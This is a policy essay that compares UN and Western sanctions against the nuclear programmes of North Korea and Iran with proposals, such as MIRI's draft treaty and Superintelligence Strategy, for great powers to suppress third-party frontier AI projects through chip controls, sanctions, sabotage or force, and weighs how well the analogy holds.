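# Where Iran and North Korea sanctions fail as analogies for suppressing third-party AI projects

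## The sanctions on Iran and North Korea, and the AI projects compared with them

Sanctions are penalties short of force that governments place on a state, a firm or a person, usually by cutting off trade, money or travel. The state that imposes them is called the sender, and whoever they are imposed on is called the target. Since 2006 the United Nations Security Council has used sanctions against the nuclear programmes of North Korea and Iran. The United States, the European Union and others have added their own.

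Some proposals for an international halt or limit on advanced AI take those two campaigns as a model. They start with an agreement among great powers, led in most versions by the United States and China, to limit frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at any given time and the work that produces them. Many states and firms would be outside the agreement, and any of them might continue frontier work. Under these proposals, the great powers could respond to such third-party AI projects as they did to Iran and North Korea, first with export controls, then with sanctions, and as a last resort with sabotage or force.

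### Fissile material and enrichment

A nuclear weapon requires fissile material, whose atoms split easily and release energy when they do. Weapon-builders use plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Plutonium forms in uranium fuel inside a reactor, and a chemical plant then has to separate it from the spent fuel. Only 0.72% of mined uranium is uranium-235, the fissile kind, according to *What is Uranium?* (2023) by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier and no use as bomb fuel.

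Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium. A plant turns the uranium into a gas and pumps it into fast-spinning cylinders called centrifuges. The heavier atoms drift towards the wall while the lighter ones stay nearer the centre, and the plant draws off the slightly richer gas. One pass enriches the gas only slightly, so plants link centrifuges in long chains, with each machine feeding the next. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5%. Specialists call uranium highly enriched at 20% and weapons-grade at about 90%.

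Those percentages are a poor guide to the work involved. Of 10,000 atoms of natural uranium, 72 are uranium-235. A plant that kept all 72 and discarded only uranium-238 would have to remove 8,560 atoms to reach 5%, leaving 1,440. It would have 360 left at 20%, 120 at 60% and 80 at 90%. Real plants lose some uranium-235, but the proportions show why the early stages take the most work, as the nuclear security specialist Sébastien Philippe explains in WTOP's *A primer on uranium enrichment as Iran’s nuclear program faces scrutiny* (2026). Most of the effort of making a bomb's worth of uranium is over by the time the material is fit for a power station. The same machines enrich uranium for power stations and for weapons, so a government can own most of what it needs for a weapon and say, truthfully or not, that it wants electricity.

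### The treaty, the inspectors and the Security Council

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect in 1970. About 190 states belong to it. A member counts as a nuclear-weapon state if it had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and every other member joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China met that condition.

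Under the treaty, reproduced in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the five recognised nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand over nuclear weapons or help anyone else make them. The other parties promise not to make or accept them, and to open their nuclear material to IAEA inspection. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, with access to equipment and know-how, and Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Article X lets a state leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests in danger.

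Each side has complaints about how the other has kept its half of the bargain. Iran has long defended its enrichment plants as an exercise of its rights under Article IV. The non-nuclear states have waited more than half a century for the nuclear states to fulfil Article VI. The treaty's review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, so they did not violate it when they built their bombs.

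Under a system called safeguards, IAEA inspectors count nuclear material and check the totals against what a government has declared. If the figures do not match or the explanations are inadequate, the agency's 35-nation Board of Governors can find the state in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council, but it cannot punish the state itself.

The UN Security Council can impose mandatory sanctions. Under the UN Charter it has fifteen members, and its five permanent members are the same five countries that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states. All UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, so its mandatory sanctions bind every government, including those that had no vote. Adopting them takes nine votes, and any permanent member can veto them by voting no, although an abstention does not count as a veto.

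The Council has no customs officers or banks, so a sanctions resolution instructs states to stop certain goods at their own borders and freeze certain accounts under their own laws. A committee of all fifteen Council members oversees the sanctions and decides by consensus. In some cases the Council adds a panel of experts, usually five to eight people, to investigate and report on breaches, as UN News' *UN sanctions* describes.

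The veto works differently at each stage of UN sanctions. New sanctions need the consent of all five permanent members. Sanctions without an end date last until the Council votes to lift them, and any permanent member can veto that decision. The expert panels that monitor sanctions usually serve for about a year at a time and lapse unless the Council votes to renew them. In this way, a Russian veto ended UN monitoring of the North Korea sanctions in 2024, and Russia and China stopped UN monitoring of the Iran sanctions in September 2026.

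### North Korea

North Korea announced on 10 January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT. It had suspended an earlier withdrawal in 1993, one day before the three-month notice period ended, and it now argued that it needed to give only one more day's notice. On 12 February the IAEA's board declared the country in further non-compliance and referred the case to the UN Security Council. *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011), from the Office of the Attorney General of Bhutan, sets out this sequence. The Council adopted nothing until July 2006, when, after North Korea launched several missiles, it told states to keep missile and weapons goods from reaching the country. It imposed the full sanctions regime that October, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test.

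The sequence below draws on the *2020 Defence White Paper* (2020) from South Korea's Ministry of National Defense, the *North Korea Sanctions Fact Sheet* (2022) from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and the list of measures kept by the UN Security Council's North Korea committee.

| Resolution | What came before it | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1718, October 2006 | First nuclear test | Nuclear and missile goods, heavy weapons, luxury goods; asset freezes and travel bans |
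| 1874, June 2009 | Second test | Nearly all arms; fuel for suspect ships; a panel of experts |
| 2094, March 2013 | Third test | Tighter limits on banking and bulk cash |
| 2270, March 2016 | Fourth test | Inspection of all cargo; aviation fuel; branches of North Korean banks abroad |
| 2321, November 2016 | Fifth test | Exports of copper, nickel, silver and zinc; helicopters; statues; most scientific cooperation |
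| 2371, August 2017 | Two tests of intercontinental missiles | Exports of coal, iron, lead and seafood |
| 2375, September 2017 | Sixth test | Textile exports; natural gas; joint ventures; new work permits for North Koreans abroad; first limits on oil |
| 2397, December 2017 | Another intercontinental missile test | Refined oil cut to 500,000 barrels a year and crude held at 4 million; industrial machinery; food exports; workers abroad to go home within 24 months |

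The purpose of the measures changed over the course of that list. In 2006 the Council mainly wanted to keep weapons parts out of North Korean hands. This is denial, which means cutting off a project's inputs. The later bans on coal, seafood, textiles, labour and statues (a state studio in Pyongyang builds monuments for foreign governments) took away the regime's foreign earnings. Their purpose was coercion, which means making the project's owner stop because continuing does it too much harm. A third purpose, deterrence, concerns other governments, which may see the target's troubles and decide not to start a project.

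Each major expansion of the sanctions on North Korea followed a test, and the near-total embargo on exports came in 2017, eleven years after the country's first nuclear test. We therefore know little about what the 2017 measures might have achieved against a country that had not yet built a bomb. As of December 2026, North Korea has about 60 assembled warheads and fissile material for at least 30 more, by SIPRI's estimate, and it is still adding enrichment capacity.

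### Iran

Iran stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran was secretly building an enrichment plant at Natanz. The IAEA and Western governments hold that Iran also had an organised weapons programme until 2003. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005, and the UN Security Council took up the case in 2006.

The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran* lists the Council's votes and what each resolution contained. Resolution 1696, in July 2006, demanded that Iran suspend enrichment and threatened measures if it refused. Iran refused, and on 23 December the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1737, which banned the supply of listed nuclear and missile goods, froze the assets of people and organisations in the programme, and told states not to teach Iranians subjects that would help it. Resolution 1747,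 three months later, extended the freezes, restricted the arms trade, and called on governments to make no new loans to Iran's government except for humanitarian and development purposes. Resolution 1803, in March 2008, banned named individuals from travel and asked states to watch Iranian banks and inspect suspect cargo. Resolution 1929, on 9 June 2010, was the last and heaviest. It banned sales of tanks, warplanes, warships and missiles to Iran, prohibited Iran from any work on ballistic missiles able to carry nuclear weapons, and froze the assets of dozens more companies.

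Security Council support for the Iran sanctions declined as the measures expanded. The votes on Resolutions 1737 and 1747 were unanimous, but Indonesia abstained on 1803 because it doubted that more sanctions would work, and Brazil and Turkey voted against 1929. Russia and China voted for all four. The Council never banned Iran's oil sales. The United States and the European Union applied the most severe economic pressure on their own authority, through American penalties on foreign companies that did business with Iran and a European oil embargo in 2012. By contrast, the Council itself banned most of North Korea's exports.

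On 14 July 2015 Iran reached a deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with Germany and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, both for fifteen years. It also agreed to change a reactor that could have made plutonium and to accept close IAEA monitoring. In exchange it got relief from UN, European and American sanctions. The Council ended its earlier resolutions on 16 January 2016, the day the deal came into operation (Congressional Research Service, *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition*, 2026).

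The negotiators had to decide what would happen if Iran cheated. Under ordinary rules, the Council would have had to vote to reimpose the sanctions, and Russia or China could have vetoed them. The negotiators instead agreed on a mechanism called snapback. If a party to the deal alleged a serious breach, the old sanctions would return automatically after thirty days unless the Council adopted a resolution to continue the relief. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so no one could use a veto to stop the sanctions from returning. The clause was to expire on 18 October 2025.

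President Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran then exceeded the deal's limits in steps, eventually enriching uranium to 60%. Britain, France and Germany began the process of restoring UN sanctions on 28 August 2025. When the Security Council voted on 19 September, the resolution to continue sanctions relief got only four of the nine votes it needed, so no member had to use a veto, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *UN Security Council Triggers “Snapback” to Reinstate Sanctions on Iran* (2025). The sanctions returned at 8 p.m. New York time on 27 September, as Sinaiee (2025) reported in *UN sanctions on Iran officially reinstated*. It was already 28 September in Europe, and both dates are in use. Russia regards the procedure as illegal, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep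 monitoring* (2026).

In December 2026 Iran has no known nuclear weapon, and American and Israeli strikes have wrecked or badly damaged its three known enrichment plants. But inspectors still cannot get into the bombed sites or account for its highly enriched uranium, as Murphy (2026) reported in November in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Iran stayed in the treaty, negotiated sanctions relief, lost it, and came close to being able to build a weapon, though no one has shown that it made one. North Korea, by contrast, left the treaty, conducted six nuclear tests and has an arsenal. Anyone who cites "Iran and North Korea" as a single precedent for AI has to say which of the two the policy is supposed to repeat.

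### What a frontier AI project consists of

A current AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called the model weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Training sets the weights. The developer starts with random values and has the model repeatedly predict the next piece of a text, across trillions of words. After each batch of predictions, the software measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. In later rounds, the developer gives the model problems to solve and strengthens whatever led to good answers. Each step is simple arithmetic, but training requires an enormous amount of it.

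For that reason the project first needs compute, which in practice means specialised AI chips. The chips in a large training run have to exchange results constantly, so developers pack tens of thousands or more into data centres with very fast internal networks and heavy cooling. A big site draws hundreds of megawatts, as much as a city, and needs a grid connection or its own power station, both of which take time to build.

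The project also needs people, from a few dozen for a lean effort to thousands at the largest companies. And it needs methods, including those for designing the model, selecting and cleaning the training data, and keeping a training run of several months from going wrong. Researchers publish some of these methods. Staff know much of the rest and take that knowledge with them when they change jobs.

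Training an AI model produces a file of weights. A trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable hardware without repeating the training. Serving millions of people takes a great many chips, but running a single copy takes only a small fraction of the chips that training took.

The methods for suppressing such a project would therefore depend on its stage. Before training, the powers could refuse to sell chips or chipmaking machines, and could stop their own cloud companies from renting computers to the developer. They could also pressure a power company or offer the leading engineers jobs elsewhere. During training, they would have to find the data centre and get its owner or the host government to switch it off. If sabotage or air strikes have a place at all, it is at this stage.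 After training, they would have to control the model file and its copies.

They would also have to define what they were forbidding. Nuclear inspectors can measure enrichment levels, and Article IV allows power stations. An agreement on AI would need its own threshold, perhaps an amount of compute in a single training run or a score on tests of dangerous abilities. It would also need to permit the ordinary use of AI in offices and hospitals.

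The legal basis differs as well. The case against Iran and North Korea began with violations of a treaty that both had joined. An outsider to an AI agreement has made no such commitment, much like India and Pakistan, which had never joined that treaty when they tested nuclear weapons. The Security Council can act without a treaty violation if it finds a threat to international peace, but it would need the consent of Russia, France and Britain as well as the United States and China. If any of those three refused, Washington and Beijing would have to rely on their own export controls and financial laws, as the United States and the European Union did when they targeted Iran's oil.

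### Who the third parties are

The comparison with North Korea brings to mind an AI project run by a hostile state that is already on bad terms with at least one great power, has little trade to lose and has some experience of smuggling. Russia would be a far richer and better-armed example than Iran or North Korea, and it can veto UN Security Council sanctions.

A friendly state, such as France, South Korea or the United Arab Emirates, is an ally or close partner of a great power. It can buy advanced chips openly, host data centres for foreign companies and ask influential partners for help. It may also be what sanctions scholars call a client, a state that depends on a great power for protection, technology or money and is useful to that power in return. Neither Iran nor North Korea had this relationship with the United States when the sanctions began.

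A firm has bank accounts, shareholders, customers and a head office in a country whose courts have jurisdiction over it, and it lacks a state's army and seat at the UN. The Security Council has experience sanctioning companies, since its Iran lists included many of them. Unlike a state, a firm can also relocate to another country.

An open-weight developer, which may be a company, a university or a state institute, publishes its models for anyone to download. Pressure on the developer can prevent its next release but cannot recall models it has already published, because people in many countries will have copies.

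AI projects often fall into several of these categories. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which released the Falcon models, is both an arm of a friendly government and an open-weight developer. Mistral is a Paris firm that has published the weights of many of its models, and France has a permanent seat on the Security Council.

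## The argument from sanctions to AI, premise by premise

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, makes the comparison most plainly. Its researchers believe that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, would lead to human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts work towards it. The obvious objection is that a country outside the coalition could carry on and overtake the members. MIRI's Technical Governance Team answers that North Korea and Iran are "good historical examples" of how the world can deal with such a country. It cites the "crippling sanctions" on North Korea and the repeated sabotage of what it describes as Iran's attempt to build nuclear weapons. The team grants that AI is analogous in many ways and different in others, but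 does not list the similarities or differences.

Governments disagree about whether Iran had decided to build a nuclear weapon. Iran denies it, and in March 2025 the American director of national intelligence told Congress that her agencies did not believe Iran was building one. Israel's government said the opposite when it bombed Iranian nuclear sites that June. If Iran was only keeping the option open, the saboteurs attacked its ability to build a bomb before it had chosen to. The AI equivalent would be attacking a data centre whose owner had not yet trained anything forbidden.

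The MIRI plan starts with inducements. Members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for approved uses, and richer members would help pay for monitoring. Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them, and members would ban imports of those countries' AI services. If a project still moved towards superintelligence, the coalition would escalate from sanctions to cyber interdiction (breaking into the project's computers to disrupt it), and then to seizing or disabling its hardware.

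*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* puts the ladder in legal form. It appears on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Outside emergencies, Article XII has members try trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before they use force. After that, they may sabotage the project, seize its chips or destroy them by military action, whether or not the country concerned has joined the treaty. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the same website, cites the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent. The strike is an awkward precedent for a treaty regime because the Security Council had not authorised it and the NPT has no clause that permits one.

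The institute's full report, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), explains why outsiders matter so much to the plan. It estimates that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, with no enforcement elsewhere, would last perhaps a couple of years before the next developer reached the same point. The proposed agreement would ban any training run of more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, about a quarter of the report's estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, so a third party could break the rule with a project well behind the frontier. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by Washington and Beijing either to bring other developers in or to "sufficiently suppress other AI development",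 and they acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

### A narrower use of the nuclear precedent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, draws on nuclear history but does not propose a halt. It argues that a voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid and neither side could verify the other's compliance.

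For rival powers, "Superintelligence Strategy" relies on mutual threats of sabotage, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that feared a rival's project would begin by spying on it. It might then secretly tamper with the training, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's centrifuges, before moving to overt cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres.

Hendrycks and his co-authors aim their nonproliferation policy at what they call rogue actors, "terrorist groups and small pariah states". Its first aim is to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Sellers would need licences that name the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer, and inspectors would visit to check that the chips were still there. Chips could also estimate their position from the time signals take to reach known landmarks, and stop working if they had been moved to a prohibited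 country. Some would need periodic cryptographic permission to keep running. They say these features would reduce smuggling without ending it. They also want companies to guard model weights and build models that refuse dangerous requests.

This plan requires much less of sanctions than MIRI's does. It aims to deny chips to targets with little money and few allies. The great powers could keep building AI, so they would not have to give up anything they forbade to others. A French or Emirati frontier project would belong to neither a pariah nor a superpower, so successful controls on North Korea would be little evidence that sanctions could stop it. Citing both proposals as support for the same analogy conflates keeping chips from terrorists with stopping everyone.

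### Six premises

The claim that great powers could suppress third-party AI projects the way they acted against Iran and North Korea depends on six premises, each of which raises a question about AI.

1. **There is a rule to break.** Iran and North Korea had both accepted one. Has any government accepted one for frontier AI?
2. **The senders can withhold an input that the project needs.** Are chips and chip factories as hard to replace as fissile material, and how much does control of them achieve if a developer can copy model weights or rent computers abroad?
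3. **The senders see violations in time.** Can they find a forbidden project, and judge how far it has got, before it succeeds?
4. **The senders can afford enforcement.** What would they lose by cutting off a profitable industry, and who would earn money by helping the target evade the rules?
5. **The senders stay united, even against their own clients.** Would a great power punish an ally or a company that it relies on?
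6. **The success that sanctions reach is enough.** North Korea got the bomb and the NPT survived. How much delay would an AI agreement need, and could it survive one failure?

The premises support different parts of the policy. Senders can withhold chips without a treaty, as long as they control the supply. Forcing a government to give up a project it already has the means to finish depends far more on the cost of the sanctions and unity among the senders. Even if the first five premises held as well for AI as they did for nuclear weapons, the policy might still be too weak, because the MIRI researchers believe that a single superintelligence could kill everyone.

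### The missing rule

The NPT still binds Iran, and it bound North Korea for years before that country left. No treaty limiting frontier AI binds anyone.

The nuclear rule made it easier to sanction Iran. Iran had agreed to declare its nuclear material, so the IAEA's board could find it in non-compliance for what it had failed to report, without proving that it meant to build a bomb. When the case reached the Security Council, Russia and China could vote for sanctions to defend a treaty they had joined, without endorsing American policy towards Iran.

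The sample AI treaty addresses the problem of intent similarly. Members would declare every cluster with more computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would also report in advance any training run above 10<sup>22</sup> operations. Article II requires them to assume that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so an inspector would only have to establish the size of the run.

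But a country that never joined would have made no declarations for inspectors to check. For such cases the drafters invoke Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". They argue that superintelligence would threaten every country so severely and so fast that self-defence may have to be pre-emptive. But training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense, and if the coalition bombed a country's data centre, that country's government could argue, with considerable legal support, that the coalition was the aggressor. The drafters say they are not experts in international law and offer the text as an illustration.

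One remedy is to recruit almost every country before a serious dispute arises. The MIRI Technical Governance Team hopes for membership at least as wide as the NPT's. The NPT took a long time to become that wide. France and China joined only in 1992, and the treaty had been in force for 36 years when the Security Council first sanctioned North Korea and Iran. People who expect superintelligence within a few years cannot plan on having that long.

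The Security Council offers a faster route. In 2004 it adopted Resolution 1540, which ordered every state to pass laws against helping non-state groups acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. No group had to sign anything for the order to take effect. A comparable resolution could forbid frontier training above a set size, if none of the five permanent members vetoed it. It would be harder to agree on because it would restrict what governments and large companies do themselves, whereas Resolution 1540 was directed at terrorists and smugglers.

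Some kinds of sanction are possible without a rule. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, although China had broken no agreement about AI. A supplier can refuse to sell for any reason. But without a rule, the great powers would find it harder to persuade countries that gain nothing from the restrictions to apply them, and to explain to the target what it would have to do to have them lifted. On this premise, the analogy holds reasonably well for chip-making countries refusing to sell, but badly for worldwide coercion like the Council's against North Korea.

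### How far the United States and China had got by December 2026

Supporters of a halt can fairly reply that they propose to create that rule. The two governments that would have to lead have at least begun to talk about AI. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue, as MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recount in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

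Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. The discussion did not cover chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during that month's trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The two governments agreed during Xi's state visit a few days later to set up a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next round of the dialogue due in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

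The White House calls these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" for the technology as a whole. The name is therefore misleading to anyone who has read the MIRI proposals, because it does not mean that the leaders are negotiating a limit on AI more capable than people.

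In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two presidents met again in Shenzhen the week after Bessent's speech. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent's account that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) added that they had agreed to establish minimum guardrails and had discussed superintelligence without defining it, but a news aggregator's summary is weak evidence for such an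 important commitment.

By December 2026 the two governments had agreed on a way to warn each other, planned to compare testing methods and shared a position on military decisions. None of that limits how large a model either may train or gives them anything to enforce against anyone else. Bessent's remark about "nonstate actors" was about keeping models away from outsiders, which is close to the nonproliferation that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. The remark did not extend to a frontier project in France, the Emirates or Russia.

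Some analysts want the talks to go further. One of them, Paul Triolo, has suggested that the governments define red lines on several dangers, including the use of AI by third parties. MacCarthy and Schonander think the next phase can't deliver this and advise both governments not to seek a binding treaty at all. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, judges that binding agreements with real enforcement are "probably not possible right now". He proposes that each country improve its own safety work and tell the other about it, and he considers a non-proliferation treaty for AI much more ambitious.

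Two other facts make joint enforcement look distant. Asked in September whether the dialogue with Washington would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, China's foreign ministry said that the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Having said so publicly, China would find it awkward to impose a rule it had written with one other country. And although the MIRI plan needs the two countries to withhold chips from outsiders together, BigGo Finance also reported that the United States tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting.

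### Whether AI is too different from nuclear weapons

Some critics think the comparison fails before anyone examines sanctions. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Lauren Kahn, who studies military technology at Georgetown University, give three reasons in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025).

The first difference between nuclear technology and AI is how general they are. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the most important geopolitical use of fission is in weapons. AI has uses in nearly every industry, most of them commercial. A government could give up enrichment and still buy electricity from other sources, but giving up AI would handicap its whole economy.

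The next issue is excludability, or how far someone can keep others from getting a thing. Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as "essentially an export cartel", and a cartel works only if its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere. They find no such input for AI. Chips come closest, since a handful of firms dominate their design and manufacture. But smugglers have moved large numbers of them, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and developers can use better methods to get more from the chips they already have. In their view, export controls give governments some time before competitors catch up, and governments should decide how to use it.

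Their remaining reason is that the value of AI, like that of aircraft or engines, depends on how good it is. Even an old, crude nuclear bomb changes a country's position in the world, so the important question with nuclear weapons is whether a country has one. On this view, an outsider gains something from each improvement in its AI, and there is no single moment that enforcement must prevent.

The objection from generality is weaker against a ban on frontier training than against a ban on AI. The MIRI researchers would let people keep using existing models, so a non-member would give up only future gains, not the technology itself. Those gains may be very large, but the sacrifice is smaller than Horowitz and Kahn's contrast suggests. Horowitz and Kahn also point out that states will have less reason to stockpile restricted chips if freely available models are good enough for most business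 and military purposes, which they think makes AI harder to control. But this partly helps anyone who wants only to stop superintelligence, because fewer countries would have a reason to try to build it.

The two sides disagree most about Horowitz and Kahn's claim that AI's value is continuous, and the history of sanctions cannot settle that question. Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence might be all-or-nothing like the bomb if it gave its creator a lasting advantage, but in 2025 they called it an "ambiguous and unproven concept". The MIRI plan assumes a threshold beyond which one project can end the human race. If that threshold exists, AI is like nuclear weapons in this respect but worse, since the world has survived several countries getting the bomb. If abilities and dangers instead increase gradually, it would be very hard to justify striking a data centre to prevent the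 next increment, and the standards for particular uses that Horowitz and Kahn prefer make more sense.

Sophia Hatz, a political scientist at Uppsala University, defends nuclear comparisons in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. She accepts most of the differences that critics list, including the speed of AI progress, the leading role of private companies and the difficulty of monitoring software. But she argues that the comparison can be useful without a close likeness, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss and helps identify approaches that are likely to fail. If a policy worked for uranium but would not work for chips, it is worth finding out why.

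One of her examples is the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make America's lead permanent. According to one work in the review, the lesson is that rivals will not think an AI agreement fair if it locks in one country's advantage. If the United States and China asked other states to stay permanently behind, those states might well object for the same reason.

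Hatz selected works that set out to derive lessons from nuclear history, so they were likely to find some. Her argument also gives limited support to the MIRI Technical Governance Team. She says that transferring a policy directly requires a closer similarity than learning from its failures does, and the team is proposing a transfer when it offers Iran and North Korea as examples of how to deal with holdouts. The team's plan does include one lesson from failure, the kind she defends. North Korea used the NPT's short exit clause on its way to the bomb. Under the team's agreement, a departing state would spend twelve months helping to neutralise its own AI clusters, and the coalition could still act against it afterwards if it raced for superintelligence.

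## Chokepoints: fissile material compared with chips and chip factories

The second premise is that the senders can withhold an input that the project needs. Such an input is a chokepoint if the project cannot proceed without it, few enough suppliers sell it that they can agree to refuse, the target cannot make it at home, and no substitute will do the same job. If any of these conditions is not met, the target can get around an embargo, though perhaps slowly and expensively.

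Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, writes in the magazine *Asterisk* that highly enriched uranium and plutonium are the limiting factor for nuclear weapons, and that computing power is the most likely limiting factor for AI. Fissile material and chips differ most in whether a determined government can learn to make them.

### What suppliers could withhold from Iran and North Korea

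Fissile material has no substitute. Producing it is the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon, according to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008). Hardly any government would sell bomb material to another, so a state that wants a weapon expects to produce its own. Suppliers can withhold only the equipment for producing it, such as reactors, separation plants, centrifuges and their special parts. The success of nuclear export controls therefore depends almost entirely on whether the target can make that equipment itself.

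By 1960 centrifuges had improved so much that American officials worried a country might use them to make uranium for bombs in secret. A State Department adviser warned that several countries could use the process if its development stayed unclassified, according to documents published by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington. Secretary of State Christian Herter and John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, persuaded Western European allies who were working on centrifuges to discuss secrecy and export controls. After India's nuclear test in 1974, exporting countries drew up a list of goods they would sell only under IAEA inspection, and began the meetings that became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

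Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a contractor to Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company. He took secret centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers home to Pakistan, which used them to enrich uranium for its bombs. Khan and a network of businessmen in several countries later sold designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

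Khan's three customers got different results. Iran copied his early centrifuge, learned to manufacture it, and had 19,000 centrifuges by 2014. North Korea had already made plutonium in its own reactor, so centrifuges gave it a second route to the bomb. Libya bought a lot of equipment but never built a working plant, and it gave up its programme in 2003. The foreign supplies saved Iran and North Korea years of design work. Once each could build its own centrifuges, suppliers could no longer stop it by refusing to sell.

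### Kemp's argument and the replies to it

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a former State Department adviser, thinks that supply controls would have failed even without Khan. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argues that nearly any state can build a basic 1960s-type centrifuge without foreign help or any materials that export controls could catch. He drew on the history of about twenty national programmes and on declassified American and British studies. He told MIT News, in *3 Questions*, that he and his colleagues also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran.

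Uranium enrichment once took nearly three times as much electricity as the city of Detroit, but centrifuges made the requirements modest. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp, who wrote that a few engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that made enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

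His explanation is that the technologies needed for a bomb "have remained static" while the industrial abilities of states grew for half a century (quoted in Nextgov's *Expert*, 2014). He says the technical barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. The remaining difficulty was running a research programme, and he names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as states whose own institutions held them back. He concludes that governments should address the reasons states want the bomb, mainly fear and prestige.

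A year earlier, Albright, Stricker and Wood had taken a much more favourable view of controls in *Future World of Illicit Nuclear Trade* (2013). They found that almost all of the roughly two dozen countries that had sought or obtained nuclear weapons in the previous fifty years "depended importantly on foreign supplies", and that nearly all had also benefited from another country's classified information. They expected developing countries to keep needing smugglers, and thought governments could catch the smugglers by watching for suspicious combinations of orders and getting manufacturers to report odd requests.

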